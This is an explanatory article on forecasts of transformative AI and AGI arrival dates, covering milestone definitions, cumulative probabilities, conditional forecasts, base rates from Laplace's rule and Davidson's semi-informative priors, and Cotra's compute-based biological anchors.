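# Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive: the models, reference classes and track records behind the probabilities

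## What does "50% chance of transformative AI by 2031" claim?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or of effect on the world. AI companies, research groups, survey panels and individual bloggers publish them, usually as a year plus a probability. The dates matter because someone who expects AI to take over the work of AI researchers next year will want different laws and investments from someone who expects this around 2050.

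"50% chance of transformative AI by 2031" combines an event, a deadline and a probability, along with conditions that the forecaster may not have written down. The claim is much weaker if any of these is vague. For example, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the news site Defense One, has a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which fits a 2% chance about as well as a 60% one.

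### The event

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the economy or society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on effects, so even a very capable system does not meet it while it stays in a laboratory. Such effects are hard to date, as historians' continuing disagreement about when the industrial revolution began shows. A forecaster who uses this milestone should therefore name a statistic, such as the growth of world output, that would settle when it has been reached.

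*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to match or beat skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but the exact test varies between forecasters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI experts and experienced forecasters, uses a test based on jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the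 cost of human labour. A system could pass either test and fail the other. For example, one that derived general relativity would fail the jobs test if it cost too much to run.

Some forecasters give no test. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), pointed out that Benaich never defined the term, so nobody will be able to tell in a year's time whether the prediction came true.

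The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses narrower milestones and defines two of them by what a company would give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines *Automated Coder* (AC) as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next milestone, *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), at roughly the point where a company would prefer automated researchers without humans to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

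These last milestones are roughly nested. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything also beats them at AI research, and an AI that beats them at AI research can presumably write code. So nobody can coherently give TED-AI a higher probability than SAR by the same date, and a person's median for TED-AI should be no earlier than their median for SAR. The gap between the two medians depends on how much the person thinks an SAR would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a short gap because a company that has an SAR can use it to build better AIs. Someone who thinks AI research is limited mostly by chips and slow experiments, rather than by a shortage of clever researchers, could expect a gap of years.

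Mowshowitz also lists six events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines: an AI system has some particular ability, AI has some effect on the physical world, humans drop out of AI research, humanity passes a point of no return, AI visibly takes over, and everyone dies. Even one person can give these events very different probabilities for the same year. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but calls it unlikely, though realistic, that humanity passes the point of no return that year.

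### The date and the probability

A forecaster who has thought the question through has a probability that transformative AI will arrive by each date. The *cumulative distribution*, F(t), is the probability that it arrives on or before date t. F never falls as t moves later, and it may never reach 100%, since transformative AI might never arrive. The *median date* is the date at which F reaches 50%. "50% by 2031" gives only one point on this curve, which isn't enough to determine the rest.

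A reader learns much more from probabilities for two dates than from a probability for one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives "powerful AI", under a stated definition, about a 6% chance by early 2027, but considers AI at least that capable more likely than not within ten years. A reader who saw only the 6% would take the writer for a sceptic.

The simplest way to fill in a curve is to assume the same chance every year, as long as the event has not happened yet. Call this yearly chance h. The probability of getting through the five years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031 without the event is (1 − h)⁵, and for a 50% forecast it has to equal one half:

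(1 − h)⁵ = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 0.129

A 50% chance over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 13% a year. The cumulative chance is then 13%, 24%, 34%, 43% and 50% at the ends of the five years, and 75% after ten. Dividing 50% by five gives 10% a year, which is too low because it comes to only 41% after five years. If "by 2031" means before 2031 begins, only four years remain, and the yearly chance rises to about 16%.

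A constant yearly chance is a simplification, and a forecaster who expects AI to speed up AI research would not accept it. In the example, the most likely year (the *mode*) is the first, with 13%, against 11% for the second year and 7% for the fifth, even though the median is five years away. In AI forecasts the mode often comes before the median, because the curve has a long tail of late dates.

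The difference between a median and a most likely year has caused confusion. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AIs doing AI research make progress far faster than humans do, from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still preparing the scenario. The team kept the story in 2027, partly because that was still his most likely year. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which summarizes the project's own correction, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent later compared the old most likely dates with new medians, and so overstated how much the forecasts had changed.

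### The conditions

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an event if something else is true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash.

The usual condition on AI forecasts is that nobody deliberately slows development down. Lifland and colleagues attach it to their forecast for SAR. Dropping the condition can change the probability a good deal. If a forecaster gives 60% to some milestone if nobody slows down, sees a 25% chance that governments or companies do slow down, and gives the milestone only 10% in that case, the overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. The milestone has gone from likely to slightly unlikely without any change of view about the technology. Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause.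 If it does, the condition fails, and nobody can mark the forecast right or wrong.

Other conditions are easier to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Lee, for one, repeats the figure without that condition. Under the same assumption, the experts put 25% on AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median expert assigned 80% to AGI arriving before 2100 at all. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. For the end of 2031, it implies a probability below 20%. These estimates are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate sets of answers.

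The same panel thinks AI is more likely to transform society by about 2040 than to reach AGI. The Institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Experts on average put 24% on the level of agriculture and another 11% on the level above it, the rise of humans. That makes 35% for something at least as big as agriculture by 2040, against about 20% for AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second a median, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the likeliest reading seems to be that many experts see "transformative AI" and "AGI" as different events, and expect AI to transform the world before it meets so strict a definition of AGI, or without ever meeting it.

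### Forecasts in late 2026

Hassabis states his view more loosely, as a window without a probability. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June his window was three to five years, give or take a year, and by October it was two to three. The end of the window therefore moved from about mid-2031 to late 2029 between June and October. Kanchwala warns that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

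| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability | Condition | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Several models plus judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% | The same, by implication | Several models plus judgement |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Later if labs or governments limit the pace | Judgement, after reading others' evidence |
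| Hassabis, October 2026, as told by Kanchwala | AGI: full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028 or 2029 | None given | None given | Judgement |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats 90th-percentile professionals, with a limit on cost | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | 50% | AGI arrives before 2100, itself 80% likely | Pooled judgement |
| The same experts | Impact at least as large as agriculture's | By 2040 | 35% | None given | Averaged judgement |

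Lifland and colleagues and Mowshowitz give probabilities for the same event in the same year, but on opposite sides of 50%. In a headline this would look like a disagreement between "likely" and "not likely", but their estimates could differ by only a few percentage points.

A large part of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel looks like disagreement about the world. Definitions may well explain some of it, because the panel's test includes a limit on cost and requires a product that is for sale. But the panel's test requires less skill, since its AGI has to beat a good professional, while TED-AI has to match the top experts. Lifland and colleagues still give the harder target at least 35% before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about 20% for the easier one by 2039. Timing also explains some of the gap. The panel answered in the spring, half a year before METR,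 an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the estimate of faster research at Anthropic that moved Lifland and colleagues more than any other evidence.

### What the number rests on

The most familiar way to justify a probability of 50%, rather than 20% or 80%, is with a frequency. If 3 in 1,000 houses of some type burn down each year, an insurer can give a similar house a 0.3% chance of burning down in the next year. The houses are the *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to guide the forecast, and the 0.3% is the *base rate*. For transformative AI, the hard part is finding past cases that are similar enough.

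A probability can also come from a stated model. The forecaster writes down how fast some quantity grows and how much of it the milestone requires, puts a range on each uncertain input, runs the calculation thousands of times and counts the share of runs that reach the milestone by 2031. That share is a property of the model, and changing the assumptions changes it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because the group now expected a smaller speedup in AI research before that point.

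A forecaster can also reach a probability by judgement, weighing the base rates, the models and anything else that seems relevant, including a suspicion that the models leave something out. Nobody else can rerun this step. It can still be useful, but the main evidence for trusting it is the forecaster's record on earlier questions.

Most published numbers mix these kinds of support. The models of Lifland and colleagues give central dates for SAR from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the forecasters then considered those results when forming their own views. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but a reader who sees only the final probability can't tell how much of it came from the calculation unless the forecaster also publishes the number from before the adjustment.

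People can grade a probability once the outcome is known, whatever its basis. A forecaster has good *calibration* if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability against the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. For events that happen 70% of the time, always answering 70% gives an average of 0.21, while always answering 90% gives 0.25, so forecasters can expect the best score when they give the probability they believe. (The main alternative, the logarithmic score, takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened and penalizes confident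 mistakes much more harshly.) However, a forecast of exactly 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2031, so the outcome of that one question can't show whether the forecast was careful or a guess.

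## Is there a reference class that gives a base rate?

Transformative AI has never arrived, so forecasters can't get a base rate by counting past arrivals, the way an insurer counts house fires. Instead, they usually count the years in which people tried to build it and failed, or other events that resemble its arrival.

### Laplace's rule

The simplest method uses only the failures. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and began by assuming that all values of p between 0 and 1 were equally likely.

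For AI, a trial can be a year of research, and a success is the arrival of AGI. If p were known, the chance of N failures in a row would be (1 − p)ᴺ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(N + 1). In the same way, the average chance of N + 1 failures is 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that N failures will be followed by one more, (N + 1)/(N + 2). What remains is the chance of success next year:

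1/(N + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession* applied to something that has never happened. The forecaster in effect adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a success and one with a failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that without them the estimate would be zero successes out of N, which would rule out every technology that doesn't exist yet.

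Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson worked this out mainly to show what is wrong with the rule. It would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. Since the rule gives far too high a probability for 1956, its estimate is probably still too high after the failures since then.

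### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's alternative keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose the starting assumptions. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly note on how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. (AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.) This person has common sense and knows some history, but not what AI systems can do. Davidson calls the resulting probabilities *semi-informative priors*. A prior is a probability assigned before looking at more detailed evidence.

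The forecaster chooses the year in which serious effort began, what counts as a trial, the chance that the first trial succeeds, and how quickly to lower that chance after failures. The speed of the decline depends on the number of imaginary successes, which is one in Laplace's rule. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100. After 100 failures, someone with one imaginary success puts the chance at 1 in 200, while someone with ten puts it at 1 in 110. Davidson prefers a value between a half and one. A value of one is convenient because a first-trial probability of 1/m then gives a 50% chance of success within the first m − 1 trials.

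With one imaginary success, the chance of success next year after n failures is 1/(m + n). To find the chance over k years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them. Almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

k/(m − 1 + n + k)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. After 70 failed years through the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the five years to the end of 2031 is 5/(299 + 70 + 5) = 5/374, or about 1.3%. A higher first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 2.9%. No first-trial probability raises the chance above 5/75, or about 6.7%, even if the forecaster was practically certain in 1956 that AGI would arrive within a year.

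Seventy years of failure count heavily against the view that AGI is easy, but much less against the view that it is hard. With m = 300, they lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so they are a weak reason for a very low forecast. A five-year chance below 0.5% requires m to be above about 900, which means having thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take nine centuries.

The ceiling of 6.7% depends on the start date. If serious effort began only in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, the ceiling is 5/31, or 16%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then, which lowers the ceiling to less than 0.1%. Davidson thinks this gives ancient years too much weight, since technology advanced so slowly then. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress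 makes the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as much as 139 to 220 modern years.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that there is no clear "first trial" at AGI, let alone one whose chance of success is related to that of all later trials. Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. He also tried models in which researchers must finish several separate tasks, or several steps in order. These models give chances close to zero in the early years, but after a few decades their yearly chances come within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided both give the same total probability for the first 100 years. A forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for there being only one. This is a decent answer about how the chance changes over time, but it doesn't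 help forecasters choose m.

Davidson chose m by looking at four reference classes. The last column of the table applies the formula above to his values.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 1.3% to 4.0% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 2.9% |
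| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 2.5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 2.0% |

Davidson finds the reference class of ambitious technologies the most informative. He lists 11 successful efforts, with a median time to completion of 75 years. The list omits failed fields, so his cautious estimate is only a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. He uses the technologies of 2020 as a check. If ten fields were each trying to build something transformative and all deserved the same optimism as AI, we should expect an implausible number of revolutions per decade. For technologies that transformed society, Davidson assumes two past cases and makes the chance in any year proportional to that year's technological progress.

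The mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. But Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI, and considers this class the least informative. The classes with better data seem to resemble AGI less. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

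### Counting compute instead of years

Calendar years treat 1965 and 2025 as equally good chances to build AGI, although far more people and computers worked on AI in 2025. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop a single system. His probabilities of AGI by 2036, as of 2021, were:

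| Unit of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with effort starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He weighted the three units equally, gave a 10% chance that AGI can't be built, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036. He also calculated that the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, and it had not.

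Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years raises the estimate because AI has grown faster than most fields. Davidson assumes that the calendar-year figures suit a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year, so a year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. This raises the chance for the five years to the end of 2031 from 1.3% to about 2.6%.

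The calculation for compute can use the same formula with doublings in place of years. It starts from even odds that AGI arrives within 299 years of ordinary research. At 4.3% growth, total research doubles about 18 times in that period. Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, based on an OpenAI study of image recognition. In that study, better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 44 in seven years, about the time in which total AI research doubled. AGI therefore has even odds of arriving within about 91 doublings of compute.

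Davidson starts the count with the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of about 100 billion, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had used about $4.6 million worth of it. Together these make about 59 doublings. Now suppose that the largest training run grows fourfold every year from 2020 to 2031. That adds 12 doublings by the end of 2026, for a total of 71, and another 10 in the following five years. The chance of AGI in those five years is

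10/(91 + 71 + 10) ≈ 5.8%

and the ceiling rises from 6.7% to about 12%.

The increase has two causes. The next five years add only 7% to the years of effort so far, but 14% to the doublings of compute. The original belief about difficulty also becomes much less pessimistic, since 91 doublings take about 45 years at two a year, instead of three centuries. Both causes depend on compute continuing to grow. If it doubled only once a year after 2020, the chance would be about 3%. They also depend on the assumption that compute drives AI progress, which someone who knew nothing about AI would have little reason to make. Davidson's central figure for compute is higher still, partly because he gives half the weight to a late start date based on estimates of the brain's computing power.

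The average of the three five-year figures, 1.3%, 2.6% and 5.8%, is about 3%.

### Rival reference classes

A forecaster can ask how often the economy changes radically instead of how long AI research might take. The economist Robin Hanson divides history into three *growth modes*: hunting, farming and industry. World output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each mode than in the one before. In 2000, Hanson took this as weak evidence that another jump might come within the next century. Someone who was sure of a jump by 2100, but had no idea when, would put the chance of one in the five years after 2026 at about 7%. Anyone less sure would give a lower figure, and the jump need not come from AI. Counting two jumps in some 10,000 years gives only a 0.1% chance for a five-year window.

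David Roodman's model of world output extrapolates the acceleration of economic growth. Over most of history, the economy grew faster as it became larger. If each doubling of output takes, say, 70% as long as the previous one, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. Real output can't do this, so the date only marks when the old pattern has to break down. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, reports in his essay series *Forecasting transformative AI* that Roodman's extrapolation leads to explosive growth (the world economy growing by more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065.

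That whole range comes after 2031, so the model gives little support to a five-year forecast. The model also fits poorly with the last two centuries, when growth stayed at a few percent a year instead of accelerating. Karnofsky suspects that this could be a "blip", but says the steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

Davidson's reviewers proposed some comparisons less favorable to AGI, but he did not work out what they imply. One was the time between the first idea of a technology and its realization. About a century passed between Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer and Alan Turing. If that were the typical wait, m would be about 100 and the five-year chance 2.9%. Flight took more than 2,000 years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, and a wait that long would lower the chance to 0.2%. The reviewers also mentioned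 immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. A class made up only of these has no successes, so the probability depends entirely on what the forecaster assumed beforehand. Davidson would treat such goals differently from AGI because no serious scientific field is working on most of them and because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible.

Another reference class is earlier predictions of AI. Karnofsky sometimes hears that today's forecasts are probably wrong because technologists have always thought human-level AI was just around the corner. He replies, citing a review of the history, that expectations of human-level AI were high mainly between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. If only one wave of predictions has failed, Laplace's rule gives the next wave a 1 in 3 chance of being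 right. The chance falls to 1 in 4 if the 1980s count as a second failed wave, and to 1 in 52 if 50 failed predictions are counted individually.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, which can have very different frequencies, and the frequencies alone can't settle which class to use. A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons is in both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and a life insurer would set very different prices for the two. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. An insurer may have enough data on smokers who run marathons. But the narrowest class for AGI contains only AGI, so it provides no statistics, and using any wider class requires deciding which similarities matter.

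The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects everyone, not only people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which facts about the case to take into account. In his view, the basic notion is the probability of one thing given another. The chance of success given that a scientific field is trying can then differ from the chance of success given that people have wanted this since antiquity, and both can be correct. But a forecaster still has to decide which one is relevant to a bet about 2031.

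Hájek was also one of the academics who reviewed Davidson's work, according to the *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Davidson credits Hájek and another reviewer, Jeremy Strasser, with the idea that the reference classes affect how quickly a forecaster should learn from failures. The forecaster should let failures change the first estimate quickly if the plausible classes disagree, but can change it more slowly if one class fits well and its members are all about equally difficult.

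The practical complaint is that people pick whichever reference class suits them, which is known as "reference class tennis". Even with correct arithmetic, Laplace's rule can give a high or low probability depending on the start date. Someone who wants a high number can say that serious work on AGI began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That leaves four failed years, so the rule gives 5/(1 + 4 + 5), or 50%, by the end of 2031. Starting in 5000 BC instead gives less than 0.1%.

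Davidson's defence is to use several classes and publish a tool that lets readers enter their own inputs. This makes the choices visible but doesn't remove them. Epoch AI says the choice of classes is subjective and greatly affects the conclusions. Hanson, another of the reviewers, writes in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that readers of less good mathematical papers, unlike readers of good ones, have to dig for assumptions scattered throughout the text.

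The estimate is also somewhat circular. Davidson writes that he sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to constrain the inputs. This is a sensible way to catch absurd assumptions, but it makes the 8% partly an opinion about AGI, so it isn't a fully independent check on such opinions. Running the method on the past would be a better test. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and checking whether the method would have been well calibrated, but he left this for future research.

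### Who has the burden of proof?

Many people, including Karnofsky at first, have reacted to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that such a wild claim needs extremely good arguments. He thinks this reaction usually comes from some simple way of looking at things that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For instance, a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain how their startup differs from the huge number that never came close.

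The most skeptical starting point Karnofsky considers for AI is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important in history. If there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, the chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is unusual even without considering AI, because most economic growth and perhaps most scientific progress happened very recently. He raises the starting probability to about 1 in 1,000, which he admits is still about a hundred times too low to support his own view.

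He then turns to Davidson's figures, which leave a much smaller gap. Karnofsky's own probabilities for transformative AI were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's for AGI were 8%, 13% and 20% for the same years. Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof isn't enormous, and that well-researched estimates can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork.

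The best reply is that the burden depends on the date, and converting probabilities into odds shows by how much. A probability of 13% is odds of about 0.15 to 1, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. Several good arguments could reasonably supply that. But a 50% forecast for 2031 needs a factor of about 32 if it starts from 3%, 16 if it starts from the 5.8% for compute, and 74 if it starts from the 1.3% for calendar years. Karnofsky was defending forecasts over several decades, and his argument gives much less support to a five-year forecast.

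A factor of 32 is still within reach, since five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if AGI is near than if it is not, would be enough. But the evidence is hard to separate. More compute leads to better test scores, which lead to more investment and earlier dates from experts, so a forecaster who counts all four separately is partly counting the same thing four times. A forecaster who started from the compute figure has already counted the growth in compute once.

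Direct evidence can also make the base rate almost irrelevant. As Davidson points out, nobody needs a semi-informative prior to predict when the next iPhone will come out once Apple has announced the date. His method leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because systems then were plainly far from AGI. AI systems are much more capable in 2026, so the same omission may now make the probabilities too low.

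For the five years to 2031, a base rate supports a starting probability of a few percent, or perhaps 10% for someone who puts a lot of weight on compute and a late start date. It supports 50% only if the forecaster chooses something like ChatGPT's release as the start date, and then the high figure comes entirely from that choice. A base rate also doesn't justify dismissing the possibility, because lowering the probability from 3% to 0.1% takes evidence about as strong as raising it from 3% to 50%.

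## What do forecasts based on computing power assume?

Compute-based forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, project the size of the largest training run year by year, and look for the year when that run becomes big enough. Davidson also used compute when he calculated a base rate from its doublings, but he did not estimate how much AGI needs.

Forecasts based on computing power only make sense if compute is the main thing holding AI back. *AI in 2030*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that it is, and that new algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. Many of the algorithms behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had the computers to run them. Researchers can also predict fairly accurately how a model's errors decline as its training run grows, using *scaling laws*,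 which are formulas fitted to experiments.

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took somewhat more than 10²³ FLOP.

### From running a brain to training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and then estimated when computers would match that speed. In 1988 he predicted about 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same approach around 2000, and according to the AI Futures Project both predicted dates in the late 2020s.

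The brain is a natural basis for comparison because it is the only thing known to have general intelligence. But Moravec's two dates are 30 years apart, which shows that the method can give very different answers. He also estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, and a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Today's AI systems get theirs from training, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished system for a second.

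### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost of training instead. Her 2020 draft report is about training a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. Cotra first estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford it.

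For the first step, Cotra treated the brain as something that had gone through training and asked how much computation that took. The answer depends on what counts as training. If it means growing up, a brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over the 32 years from birth to full maturity, or about a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this was far too low, because evolution gives a newborn a head start and human engineers usually build things less efficiently than nature does. Also, if so little compute were enough, the largest AI systems of the time should already have been transformative. After adjusting for these points, she put the median for this "lifetime anchor" at about 10²⁸ FLOP.

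At the other extreme, training could mean the whole of evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm. This comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The anchors in between assume a model that does about as much computing per second of experience as a brain does, and then estimate how much experience is needed to train it. The estimate depends heavily on the *effective horizon length*, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is almost immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a company. Every example would then require months of simulated experience, so a horizon ten times longer means training takes about ten times as much computing. Cotra considered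 this length the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns about as efficiently as a growing child, after adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers in the model as there are bytes in human DNA | 10³³ | 10% |
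| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after a million to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Developers have to repeat evolution's search | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Some of the medians are based at least roughly on biology, but Cotra used her judgement to decide how to weight the anchors, and without the weights there would be no probability distribution.

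For the second step, Cotra extended three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, until the total reduction reached a ceiling. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would grow rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. She based that limit on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

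Cotra's calculation gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. She thought these figures overstated the chance that transformative AI would be built by the early dates, because regulation and other obstacles could get in the way. For late dates she thought they understated it, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes.

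Two years later, Cotra (2022) shortened her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She now thought that less capable AI would be enough to transform the world, and that training with short horizons might produce it. AI had also improved faster than she expected. As reasons for a later date, she cited possible regulation, the enormous investments needed, and the difficulty of turning capable AI into economic impact.

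### Effective compute and a worked example

Better algorithms and bigger computers both bring AGI closer, and forecasters combine them into a single quantity, *effective compute*. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines it as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much out of one FLOP as those of 2020 got out of ten, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁷ in 2020 terms. The requirement can then stay fixed while effective compute grows towards it. For the largest training run,

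effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

so the yearly growth factors multiply. After 2025, Cotra's trends give about 1.41 for spending, 1.32 for prices and, if algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, another 1.32 for software. Together they make about 2.5 a year.

With a constant growth factor g, the waiting time is

years = log₁₀(required compute ÷ present compute) ÷ log₁₀(g)

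Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 10²³ FLOP. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the gap is a factor of 10¹². If that gap shrinks by a factor of 2.5 each year, each factor of ten takes 2.5 years, so closing it takes 30 years, until 2050. Cotra's median is also 2050, though the match is partly luck, because her model has faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later.

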